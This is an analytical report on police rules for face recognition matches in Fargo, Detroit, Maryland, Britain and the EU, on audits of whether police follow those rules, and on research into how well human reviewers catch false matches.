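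Within a week, on 20 March 2026, Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, issued a temporary directive on face recognition. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) lists its five requirements. Only the criminal investigation division may use face recognition, and a unit commander must approve each case beforehand. Searches must go through a state or federal body, and not through another police department's system. The unit commander must also track every submission.

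According to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*, Zibolski said his department did not know how West Fargo ran or supervised its software. But the mistake in Angela Lipps's case was about which picture West Fargo had searched, and officers could also send the wrong picture to a state centre. The permanent policy, the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (25 March 2026), addresses this more directly by telling officers to submit all the probe images from an incident and to record which agency ran the search.

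Under the permanent policy, officers may search for an unknown suspect in a felony or serious misdemeanour only after other ways of identifying the person have failed. They must treat the result as a lead and may not base any law enforcement action on it alone. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, a supervisor must check that officers have taken or attempted "all practical investigative steps" and that independent evidence supports the match.

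This supervisor's check is the most useful part of the policy. KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026) reports that Lipps's lawyers said they had seen no sign that officers investigated whether she had travelled to North Dakota. Zibolski said that under the new process a supervisor might have told the detective to "try a, b and c" before going to the prosecutor.

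The policy is looser than Detroit's because it has no rule on lineups and doesn't explain what makes evidence independent. Its examples of further evidence include bank records, which later cleared Lipps, and open social media accounts, which can show where a person was on the day of the crime. But the Fargo detective appears to have used Lipps's social media pictures to compare her face with the suspect's, which only repeated the software's comparison.

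Fargo police did not interview Lipps until December 2025, five months after her arrest, which Zibolski blamed on poor communication with the county jail. Investigators now also check the jail's booking list every day for names from their own cases. This will not prevent a wrongful arrest, but it could shorten the detention that follows.

### State laws

A police department's policy applies only to its own force. West Fargo, for example, still uses its Clearview software and lends it to other agencies, Biometric Update reports. Maryland's Senate Bill 182, passed in 2024, is among the more demanding state laws, which can bind every force in a state.

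Under the Maryland law, a face match may not be the sole basis for probable cause or a positive identification. A second clause allows police to use a match for either purpose only with "additional, independently obtained evidence establishing probable cause or a positive identification". Read literally, the second clause requires the additional evidence to be sufficient without the match.

Its weakness is the phrase "independently obtained". An officer could argue that a witness's choice from a lineup is a positive identification obtained separately from the search. The ACLU of Maryland asked the state police to rule out this argument in a model policy that every Maryland force using face recognition must follow. The ACLU proposed Detroit's wording and cited six arrests that each rested on a false match and a mistaken human identification, including Alonzo Sawyer's arrest in Maryland.

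The law may also fail to help someone in Kimberlee Williams's position. Detectives in two of the three counties did not know that her name had come from face recognition, so they would not have known to apply a rule about face matches.

Counts of the states with laws on police face recognition vary. Royal Examiner named 15 at the start of 2025, and the Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition* also gives 15. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counts 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions. The sources probably define such laws differently, since some laws deal only with footage from officers' body-worn cameras.

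The number of states with a rule like Maryland's is smaller than any of these totals, which include different kinds of laws. In *The Face of Criminality*, Jones sorts state rules into limits on probable cause, limits to serious crimes and requirements for meaningful human review. New Jersey requires notice to defendants. Montana and Utah require a warrant before the search, as Tech Policy Press' *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* explains. A warrant requirement protects people from searches without good reason, but it does little to prevent false matches. A judge who sees a picture of someone committing a crime will usually have grounds to approve the search, and nobody yet knows whom it will return.

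California's Assembly Bill 1814, debated in 2024, would have barred police from using a facial recognition match as the sole basis for an arrest or search. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the state's police chiefs supported the bill and ACLU California Action opposed it. Robert Williams objected that Detroit's police had done what the bill would require, "but it didn't help" (quoted in Biometric Update's *California bill on police use of facial recognition passes second reading*). The "sole basis" wording would not have protected him, because the detectives in his case had a lineup identification as well as the match.

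In Florida, two bills in the 2026 session would have required police to have a basis independent of face recognition before any lineup. Neither received a hearing, according to Right on Crime, a conservative group that campaigns on criminal justice. The group describes another Florida case in which such a rule might have helped. Orlando police already had a policy of treating face recognition matches only as leads when they ran a search in a hotel fraud case. The search returned a decades-old police photograph of Beau Burgess, whom a hotel employee then picked from a lineup. Burgess had a timecard showing he was at work 70 miles away. Officers also had body camera footage of the real suspect, whom they had ordered off the premises.

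### Intelligence, not evidence, in Britain

British guidance is close to a rule that police may use a match only as a lead. The UK government describes a retrospective match as "only ever one piece of intelligence" in a wider investigation. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, says in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that officers must corroborate a possible match through further enquiries.

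The distinction between intelligence and evidence matters most in court, where a match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identity. It offers less protection against arrest, because British police can arrest on reasonable suspicion and intelligence can contribute to that suspicion. A rule about proof at trial would not have prevented Alvi Choudhury's arrest.

HMICFRS notes that no comprehensive statute covers this use of face recognition. The Home Office consulted on one from December 2025 to February 2026, and the King's Speech in May confirmed that it would be part of a Police Reform Bill. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* summarises the plans the government has since set out. A new oversight body would be able to pause deployments and would be consulted on a code of practice. Police would have to show independent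 test results on bias. Similar rules would apply to some private uses, such as cameras in shops.

These measures cover when police may use the technology and how well it works. They do not settle what an officer needs before making an arrest, though the code of practice might. William Webster, the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, wants to know which safeguards will be in the law and which in the code, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that codes offer "little legal accountability if breached".

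Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reports that Big Brother Watch and 11 other groups have proposed their own minimum protections, including that police should search only images that are up to date and lawfully obtained. This is relevant to Choudhury's case because his picture was more than four years old and came from an earlier wrongful arrest.

### Two reviewers under the EU's AI Act

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires at least two people to separately verify and confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing them with a database, so the rule covers police face searches. But EU or national legislators can remove the requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum if they consider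 it disproportionate.

Article 26(10) covers searches of recorded images in criminal investigations. Police must ask a court, or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review, to authorise the search beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect if it is based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. A search to identify an unknown man in a shop's footage, as in Robert Williams's case, seems to fall within this exception and so would probably not need authorisation.

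Even when the exception applies, another part of Article 26(10) bars police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. Police must also record each use in the police file, which regulators can ask to see. The EU's rule on evidence is therefore a "not the sole basis" rule with an extra reviewer.

Neither article applies yet to police face searches. The Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

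### How the rules compare

| Rule | Trigger | Reviewer | Corroboration required | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detroit, 2024 | A face search in a listed violent crime or home invasion | Two examiners and a supervisor for the match, two commanders for the arrest | Independent, reliable evidence before a lineup and before an arrest | Lead report goes with the warrant request, and to prosecutors if they charge |
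| Fargo, 2026 | A face search, usually after other methods have failed | A supervisor, before the search and before the case goes to a prosecutor | Match not the sole basis for any action; independent evidence before the case goes to a prosecutor | Officers record the search in their reports |
| Maryland, 2024 | Use of a match to establish probable cause or identity | None named in the corroboration clause | Independently obtained evidence that establishes probable cause or identity | None in the corroboration clause |
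| UK guidance | A possible match in a retrospective search | A trained operator, then the investigating officer | Further enquiries, of no specified kind | No separate rule in the government's factsheet |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | An identification by a remote biometric system | Two competent people, unless the law exempts the police | Match not the sole basis for a decision with an adverse legal effect | Police file, which regulators can ask to see |

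### One robbery under three rules

Suppose a man robs a petrol station at night. The cashier sees his face for a minute and a camera records him. A face search returns Mark, who lives in the same city and has an old conviction for robbery, and a trained examiner agrees that the faces look alike. The table shows what police could do next under rules of different strengths, assuming a judge applies the usual test of probable cause.

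| What police have | Lead only | Not the sole basis | Independent evidence before a lineup or arrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The match and the examiner's agreement | Lineup, but no arrest | Lineup, but no arrest | Neither |
| The match and Mark's old conviction | Lineup, but no arrest if the match itself cannot count | Lineup, and perhaps an arrest | Neither, since the conviction is not evidence of this robbery |
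| The match and the cashier's choice of Mark from a lineup | Arrest | Arrest | No arrest, and no lineup should have taken place |
| The match and records placing Mark's phone at the petrol station during the robbery | Lineup, and perhaps an arrest | Lineup, and probably an arrest | Lineup, and perhaps an arrest |

On paper, a lead-only rule can be stricter than a "not the sole basis" rule. If the match is only a lead, it should not count toward probable cause, and Mark's conviction is not enough by itself. A "not the sole basis" rule lets police count the match together with the conviction. In practice the two rules tend to give the same result, because the cashier's choice from a lineup is enough for an arrest under both.

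Suppose Mark was working a night shift across town. Police would find this out if they sought his phone records or called his employer, but the Detroit directives only require them to look for evidence against him. Fargo's requirement to take all practical investigative steps comes closer to requiring an alibi check. So does the expectation in an earlier version of the UK government's factsheet that officers will follow up all reasonable enquiries. An explicit duty to find out where the candidate was at the time of the crime would have helped Richardson, Burgess and Lipps.

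### Would strict rules leave crimes unsolved?

Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project told Royal Examiner that police argue they need face recognition to solve crimes. The UK government cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took about 14 days without the technology and typically minutes with it. The government's examples of people identified this way include Phillip Thompson, who then admitted burgling 79 properties, and 127 suspects in the riots of August 2024.

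Strict rules could prevent some of these successes. Detroit's list of crimes leaves out bank fraud and burglaries of empty homes and shops, so police there could not run a search for many offenders like Thompson. Under the lineup rule, if Mark did rob the petrol station but left no fingerprints and had no phone with him, Detroit's police might have the right name and a good witness but be unable to ask the witness to identify him.

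The usual reply is that a corroboration rule restricts arrests and lineups but not face recognition searches. Police in South Wales could still get a name in minutes and use some of the 14 days they had saved to check it. Kinsey thinks face recognition can help solve crimes, and that police can get this benefit while following public and accountable rules.

The benefits are also poorly measured. The South Wales figure measures how long it takes to identify someone, not how many identifications were right or how many crimes would otherwise have gone unsolved. British inspectors found that forces generally could not show that retrospective searches had improved their performance, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Margaret Kovera, a psychologist who studies eyewitness identification, told Royal Examiner that face searches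 put more innocent people in front of witnesses as suspects, so a smaller share of identifications will be correct. A wrongful arrest can also let the real offender go free.

The reply is persuasive for corroboration rules but less so for limits on the type of crime. Banning searches in theft cases loses correct leads as well as false ones, while requiring independent evidence loses only the cases in which police can find none. Some suspects in those cases will be guilty, but police cannot tell which ones when a match is all that connects them to the crime. They would have to keep investigating or drop the case, as they do with an anonymous tip.

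## Are these rules followed?

Inspectors in England and Wales and reporters in the United States have both found some police officers who treated a face match as enough without corroboration. Neither group could say how often this happens, mainly because few forces keep track of what follows a search.

### The 2026 inspection in England and Wales

In November 2025 the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, commissioned the policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine retrospective face searches. Its tasks included finding out whether the bias in the Police National Database algorithm had affected anyone, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. In March and April 2026 inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven police forces, including London's Metropolitan Police and the much smaller Dorset force. They published their report in November 2026.

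Experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a match, but less experienced ones often understood this less well. Some "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to the report, as quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Biometric Update adds that less experienced investigators are also more likely to request a search. The officers most likely to receive a match may therefore be the ones who least understand that they must corroborate it.

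Inspectors also found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the software that it "led to inappropriate investigative action". A small number of cases from a few forces can't show how often this happens. Some of these officers may have known the rule on corroboration and ignored it. If so, a supervisor who asks to see the other evidence would help more than further training.

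Alongside the inspection, the Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database, 13% of those eligible. A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

The survey had so few replies that it is only a rough guide. People who answer a survey about facial recognition may be more interested in it than their colleagues, so the true level of knowledge could be lower. The respondents also had access to the database, and most guidance and training is for the people who operate it, so investigators who only receive the results may know less. On the other hand, an officer who is wrong about what counts as evidence in court can still check a suspect's alibi before arresting him.

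### Who checks the searches?

Police forces are supposed to audit 1% of their face search records. The inspectors cited figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council on how many forces did so.

| What the force did | Number of forces |
| --- | --- |
| Audited the correct number of files | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the Police National Database | 2 |
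| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

The groups add up to 43, the number of territorial police forces in England and Wales, so each force seems to appear once. Two forces audited exactly the required number of files and ten audited more, so 12 of the 43 met the minimum. Some of the 22 forces with missing or incomplete returns, just over half the total, may have done their audits without reporting them properly, but the national body that sets the requirement cannot tell whether they meet it.

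A 1% audit also detects violations much more reliably in a large force than in a small one. Biometric Update reports that two forces made over 25,000 search requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than a thousand. A 1% sample would therefore be about 250 files in the large forces and fewer than ten in the small ones. If officers act without corroboration after one search in 50, a random sample of 250 files would contain about five such cases on average, and almost certainly at least one. A sample of ten would contain none about 82% of the time. The auditor would also have to follow each case beyond the search, since a justified search can still lead to a hasty arrest.

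Big Brother Watch pointed out that forces do not record some searches at all. Its legal officer, Jasleen Chaggar, said that people could become suspects "without any record of why they've been accused". An audit of search files would not find these cases.

### What the inspection could not establish

Ministers had asked whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, but HMICFRS could not establish this "with certainty". To do so, inspectors would need to know which arrests began with a face search, whether police had arrested the right person, and how errors were distributed across demographic groups. Forces often lacked the information to judge even how much face searches had helped their investigations. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that the bias did no harm.

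The inspectors made 16 recommendations. They said every force should have a policy on face searches by 30 June 2027. By the same date, the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, should review the training of database users and add guidance to the national training for investigators, and officials should review the audit requirements. The inspectors also said the Home Office should introduce a requirement for a statutory code of practice.

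By the end of 2027, the National Police Chiefs' Council should decide what information forces must record, and officials should make sure forces collect enough to assess outcomes. The government should also set up independent oversight and make training mandatory. If police meet the 2027 deadline, the first full year of comparable figures will be 2028.

Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the council, said work was already under way on the areas the recommendations cover. She repeated that investigators must check further before acting. But officers had already received this instruction, and HMICFRS cannot order a force to comply.

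### Arrests without other evidence in the United States

In January 2025 the Washington Post published an investigation into what US police do after facial recognition software finds a match. Most departments do not have to report their use of the software and few keep good records, so the reporters focused on 23 departments with detailed records. Fifteen of these, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this broke the department's own rule that officers must corroborate a match.

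The reporters also reviewed the eight wrongful arrests then known. They concluded that police could have ruled out most of these suspects with basic checks, such as confirming an alibi, comparing tattoos, or following up DNA and fingerprints from the scene. Some officers wrote as if the software's results were conclusive, and one police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

Fifteen out of 23 is a high proportion, but it counts departments, not arrests, so a department that arrested one person on a match alone counts the same as one that did so every month. The 23 are also not a random sample of US police. Departments that keep detailed records may well be more careful than others, which would make the national proportion higher. But departments that use the software heavily may also keep more records and have more chances to break the rule, so the sample could instead overstate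 the national proportion.

### The Information Commissioner's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited police forces, with their agreement, to check whether they have the policies, records and oversight that such a rule needs. Its staff reviewed procedures, interviewed officers, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the technology. According to the ICO's *Facial recognition in policing*, the first five audits produced 107 recommendations. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the forces accepted 93 of them fully and 14 in part.

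Compliance was generally better for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches, although live cameras attract far more public criticism. Greater Manchester Police was rated "reasonable" for its live system but only "limited" for retrospective searches, because the force had no policy on using the Police National Database and had not defined who was responsible for what.

The gap was similar at the Metropolitan Police, which the ICO audited later in 2026. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports 18 recommendations on retrospective searches and 11 on live use. The three urgent ones all concerned retrospective searches. The force's data protection officer seemed "detached from the oversight and management" of these searches. Staff said they searched the national database only if the force's own system found nobody,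 but the force had not documented this process properly. The ICO still rated both uses "reasonable".

These ratings concern the handling of personal data, so a good rating does not show that officers corroborate their matches. An auditor can find a lawful basis, a training plan and a secure database at a force whose detectives make arrests based on a match alone. The published summaries can also lack detail. Computer Weekly noted that the summary for South Wales and Gwent gave each recommendation's priority and the type of system it applied to, but no specifics.

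The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that Police Scotland also had no specific policy on retrospective searches. It counted 81 positive results from 4,006 searches, or about 2%. Of the 81 results, 57 came from the Police National Database and 24 from a separate database of child abuse images. When most searches produce nothing, the number of searches is a poor guide to the number of people at risk, so a force also needs to record how many searches produced a name and what officers then did.

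### Fewer searches in Detroit

Detroit's police ran 100 face searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. Only one of the 2025 searches produced a lead. The settlement with Robert Williams, which restricted searches to certain crimes, took effect halfway through this period.

The fall shows that police used the software less, but not that the software or the examiners became more accurate. Accuracy depends on what share of the leads named the right person, and that share can't be measured from the single lead in 2025. There may have been few leads because examiners rejected weak candidates that they would once have passed on, or because the offenders were not in the gallery.

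If Detroit had no new wrongful arrests in 2024 and 2025, that would be only weak evidence that officers had become better at handling matches. In 2023, police ran 100 searches and made one known wrongful arrest, that of Porcha Woodruff. At that rate, there would be about a 69% chance of no wrongful arrests from the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025.

Fewer searches protect people, because someone whose photograph never comes up in a search cannot be falsely matched. However, the yearly figures do not show how much of the fall was due to the settlement. The department had already tightened its rules in August 2023, after Woodruff sued, and detectives may have become wary of the software after three publicised wrongful arrests. The figures also leave out any crimes that police would have solved with more searches, so they do not show whether the reduction was worthwhile.

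### What makes officers follow a rule?

A supervisor's sign-off can stop a bad case before it harms anyone, provided the supervisor checks the right thing. Detroit's supervisors at first checked only whether two faces looked alike. Supervisors there and in Fargo must now look for independent evidence, which is more promising, but neither department appears to publish how many requests its supervisors turn down. Even a record of no refusals could mean either that the detectives do excellent work or that the supervisor approves every request without checking it.

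Most other checks depend on search logs, although logs do not prevent anything by themselves. The Washington Post could examine only departments with detailed records, and Detroit's audit of past cases relied on a search log. HMICFRS singled out West Yorkshire Police's FaceReveal software for managing and analysing search cases effectively. Logs that officers fill in by hand are less reliable, because an officer who wants to hide a search can leave it out. Software that records every search automatically would prevent such omissions on the force's own system, but it would not capture a name that another force or a bank sends by email.

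The case for outside audits is stronger, at least for finding problems. The ICO found that Greater Manchester Police lacked a policy, while most forces in England and Wales could not show that they had completed their own audits. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* quotes Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, as saying that police in England and Wales are "marking their own homework". He was talking about claims of high accuracy, but the criticism applies equally to forces' audits of themselves. So far, the ICO has promises and action plans. A second round of audits could show whether the forces followed through, and whether arrests changed as a result.

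Under court supervision, Detroit risks a penalty if it breaks the terms of its settlement before June 2028, because Williams's lawyers can go back to the federal judge. The drop in searches is consistent with this pressure having an effect, but Detroit is a single city with no comparison group. Whether the new habits last won't be clear until the court's power ends.

Judges can also exclude evidence that police obtained improperly, which should give detectives a reason to build a case properly. But courts have rarely insisted on this. The MacArthur Foundation's *The faults of forensic facial recognition* cites a report from Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, which found that courts had failed to apply limits that are standard for other forensic methods. Exclusion also comes too late to help most of the people in the known cases, because prosecutors dropped their charges before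 trial. And it depends on the defence finding out about the search.

A rule about what a court will accept also cannot influence officers who don't know it. In the Home Office survey, about a third of users were wrong or unsure about the British rule.

People can sue for damages even after prosecutors drop the charges, when excluding evidence can no longer help them. Detroit paid Williams $300,000, but the directives he won in the same settlement probably matter more to other residents. The rules also changed after Woodruff sued. In Fargo, however, the police chief restricted face searches before Angela Lipps sued, which suggests that publicity can also lead police to change their rules.

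In the US, qualified immunity limits lawsuits against police officers by protecting them from paying damages unless they broke a clearly established legal rule. An officer with an AI match and a lineup identification can argue that no such rule forbade the arrest. The judge who let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit proceed in Kentucky took a firm view of arrests based only on AI, but one trial judge cannot settle the law nationwide. Damages also usually come from the city's budget and arrive years later, so they may have little effect on the detective.

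None of these sources compares police forces that have a given safeguard with similar forces that do not. The most defensible combination of safeguards is an automatic log, a supervisor who must see independent evidence, and an outside auditor who follows cases through to arrest. A court or regulator would then need the power to act on the auditor's findings. Each part covers a known weakness in another, but the evidence for the combination is mostly reasoning from past failures.

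### Can a human-oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of how governments use algorithms, thinks better enforcement would not solve the main problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some banned decisions made solely by a machine, while others left the final decision to a person or required meaningful human involvement.

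Green starts from the empirical claim that people are generally poor at catching an algorithm's mistakes. If that is right, a rule that relies on human review gives little protection. But the rule still reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a tool that it could not otherwise defend. When critics point out that the tool makes errors, the agency can answer that a person always makes the final decision. When an error causes harm, the agency and the software company can blame that person, despite having chosen the tool and designed the work around it.

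Events in Britain closely match the first part of this argument. Police chiefs went back to a lower threshold despite knowing that the national database algorithm was biased. Ministers pointed to "manual safeguards", and the ICO lists staff training among the measures taken to reduce the risk. Yet most users surveyed in 2026 could not remember any recent training. The human check helped justify keeping a flawed algorithm in use, and officials had little evidence that the check worked. Officials did plan to replace the algorithm.

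Green is right that organisations have an incentive to blame the reviewer. Detroit's police chief, for example, blamed the detective, not the software, for Woodruff's arrest. The detective may also have deserved blame, since she could have gone back to the witnesses, but holding her responsible does not excuse the department. Williams's settlement put its duties on the city, not on the detective who arrested him. A court or legislature can prevent organisations from shifting all the blame to reviewers by making the organisations answerable too.

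A defender of the rules could also say that they failed because nobody enforced them. HMICFRS found that experienced investigators generally understood the limits of a match, so people are capable of the task. This reply works better for corroboration than for review, because a detective can ask an employer for a timesheet without being an expert at comparing faces. Most of Green's criticism concerns people who must judge an algorithm's output, so it applies less to a rule that makes them find a new fact. It still applies in part, because an agency can advertise a corroboration rule as a safeguard while its officers ignore it.

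Green would keep people involved in decisions, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show by experiment that its planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that case before the agency could go ahead. The agency would bear the burden of proof, whereas now a person who is wrongfully arrested usually has to show that the safeguard failed.

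Green's requirements would have changed the British debate, because police would have needed evidence about their reviewers before returning to the lower threshold. But an agency can treat those requirements as paperwork as easily as a detective can ignore a warning on a match report. Twenty-two forces sent incomplete returns, or none at all, for a simple audit of their own files. Green's proposal would need an outside body that could refuse permission, and experiments realistic enough to show how reviewers perform on ordinary police images.

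## How well do human reviewers catch false matches?

Untrained people can reject most false face matches when the photographs are sharp and nobody tells them the software's result. They do worse on the most convincing lookalikes, which are the false matches that remain when the software uses a strict threshold. Police reviewers may also have to work from blurry images and long candidate lists, and they know the software flagged these people.

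### An experiment with 801 reviewers

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested people on the errors of four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. The researchers searched passport-style photographs of 2,087 people for pairs of different people whom an algorithm would wrongly match. For each algorithm, they set four thresholds, at which it would wrongly match one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million such pairs. From each of the three ranges between these thresholds, they chose the three false matches with the highest similarity scores.

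Each of the 801 volunteers saw 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine of them false matches and three true. The volunteers had no training in comparing faces and no time limit, and they did not see the algorithm's result. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the pictures showed different people to absolutely certain that they showed the same person. The researchers counted "not sure" as rejecting the match.

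The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest range, about 10% in the middle range (inferred from the paper's sensitivity scores) and 21% in the highest. The researchers write in their discussion that detection "dropped by more than half", but in their results it fell only from 91.5% to 79%, while false acceptances more than doubled.

The volunteers also recognised only 67% of the true matches. This matters because a reviewer who always answered "different" would catch every false match but miss every true one. The study design may have encouraged that answer, since three-quarters of the pairs showed different people. The true matches were also the lowest-scoring ones above the top threshold, so they were harder to recognise than most.

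Suppose a set of searches returns 45 right candidates and 100 wrong ones, as in the earlier example of a gallery of one million faces. Reviewers as accurate as these volunteers were in the highest range would keep about 30 of the right candidates and 21 of the wrong ones, raising the share that are right from 31% to 59%. Review would be worth doing, but about two in five of the people approved would still be innocent lookalikes.

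### Fewer errors, but harder ones

A low threshold lets through many pairs of people who look only roughly alike, and reviewers can easily tell most of them apart. Raising the threshold removes those pairs first, so the remaining false matches are between people who look very alike. The table uses the volunteers' results to show the effect on a million comparisons between different people.

| False match rate | False matches in this range | Share that reviewers accept | Left after review |
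| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 8.5% | 77 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 9 | 21% | 2 |

With the threshold at one in 1,000, reviewers see the matches in all three rows and miss about 88 false ones. At one in 100,000, they see only those in the last row and miss about two. Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings increase the risk in systems that rely on human oversight. That is true of each match a reviewer sees, but the total number of errors still falls. An agency should therefore keep the strict threshold and expect less from its reviewers.

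People and algorithms tend to have trouble with the same faces. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged whether pairs of faces matched before seeing an open-source algorithm's answer. They made the same mistake on 26% of the pairs that the algorithm got wrong, but erred on only 11% of the pairs that it got right.

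The false matches that fool algorithms only partly overlap with those that fool people, and the overlap may vary by algorithm. Volunteers in the Edakoth study accepted about 17% of the hardest false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth, as calculated from the study's sensitivity scores. Algorithms may rely on different facial features and so confuse different pairs of strangers. If an algorithm ignores a feature that people notice, such as a scar, reviewers can easily catch the resulting errors. An agency could therefore choose between two equally accurate algorithms by testing which one's mistakes its staff catch more often.

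But each algorithm supplied only three false matches per range, so one very convincing pair of lookalikes could explain much of the difference between algorithms. Because some pairs appeared in more than one version of the test, the 21% figure comes from nine different pairs of faces and the 67% figure from six. With 801 volunteers, the study measured reactions to those pairs precisely, but other pairs could give quite different percentages.

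### Candidate lists and poor images

A police reviewer usually starts with a list of candidates rather than a single pair. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) was the first published test of people on realistic lists. For each applicant, students saw the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million Australian passport photographs. Half the lists included an earlier picture of the applicant. The students had to pick that picture or say that it was absent, and they were right on 45% of the lists for adults and 39% of those for children.

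The software in that test is now old, but better software does not make the reviewer's job easier. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) summarises a comparison by Clothier and colleagues, in which newer algorithms listed closer lookalikes than older ones did, and examiners became worse both at finding the right person and at noticing that the person was absent. The same review describes an experiment in which Australian government face examiners searched lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. With longer lists, they found the right person less often and picked more wrong ones.

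The Michigan analyst who picked out Robert Williams had far longer lists, with 243 candidates from each of two algorithms. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reports from the court documents that Williams's expired licence photograph came ninth on one list but was missing from the other. Neither list included his current licence photograph, which was also in the database. The analyst noted that the probe image was poor, yet reported several features that were consistent between the two faces. The analyst should have given more weight to the missing photographs than to those features.

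Merino and colleagues also measured how much poor image quality limits reviewers. They asked 100 people to compare sharp custody photographs with shrunken versions of other photographs. When the eyes in the shrunken photograph were 10 pixels apart, participants were right 50.7% of the time, about as often as by guessing. At five pixels, they were right 35.9% of the time. Their confidence was still 77% at 10 pixels and 71% at five, so reviewers cannot rely on how certain they feel to recognize when a comparison is beyond human ability.

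Edakoth's volunteers avoided these difficulties because they compared one pair of images at a time, and the images were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front. The researchers expect people to do worse on lists, and they point out that a national database contains closer lookalikes than their 2,087 subjects could supply. Trained staff might do better than the volunteers, which would partly offset these effects.

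### Do training and talent help?

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that the average person is wrong in 10–30% of judgements when comparing unfamiliar faces, depending on the test, while some people are consistently almost perfect and others do barely better than guessing.

In 2018 Phillips and colleagues tested several groups on 20 difficult pairs of face images. Untrained people had a median score of 68%, while forensic face examiners and super-recognisers (people with exceptional natural ability) did better. The best algorithm from 2015 also scored 68%, and the best from 2017 scored 96%, according to *Face masks and fake masks*.

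Years on the job do not produce the examiners' advantage. White and colleagues tested 24 passport officers who checked candidate lists daily and had served for eight years on average. They did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist examiners, who had received more training and compared faces for much of the day, beat both groups by 20 percentage points. This group was small, and the passport office may have selected people already good at the task, so training may not explain the whole gap.

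Professional examiners are wrong about 30% of the time on simulated searches, according to earlier work reviewed in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025). They also tend to be more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which gives innocent people some protection. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) note in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* that super-recognisers are similarly cautious on difficult pairs.

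The evidence for training courses is weaker. Stewart and Kukucka describe the benefits as small and inconsistent, although Edakoth and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices improved after learning which facial features to examine. Stewart and Kukucka also report that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained staff at seven US agencies ran nearly 60,000 searches.

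Given these differences, a certificate or a long career is weak evidence that a particular officer can do the job. A force could instead test its reviewers on false matches from its own software and assign the work to those who catch the most.

### What else reviewers see

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or other evidence should have led one to reject it. Researchers measure it in face matching by showing people a verdict that is sometimes wrong.

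Howard and colleagues asked 376 volunteers whether pairs of faces showed the same person. Some pairs had a label with an earlier judgment of "same" or "different" from a computer or a person. Both kinds of label influenced the volunteers equally, although they said they trusted computers more. Volunteers who saw labels could tell faces apart as well as those who didn't, but they needed less resemblance to answer "same" after seeing a "same" label. This suggests that telling reviewers to look harder would not remove the bias.

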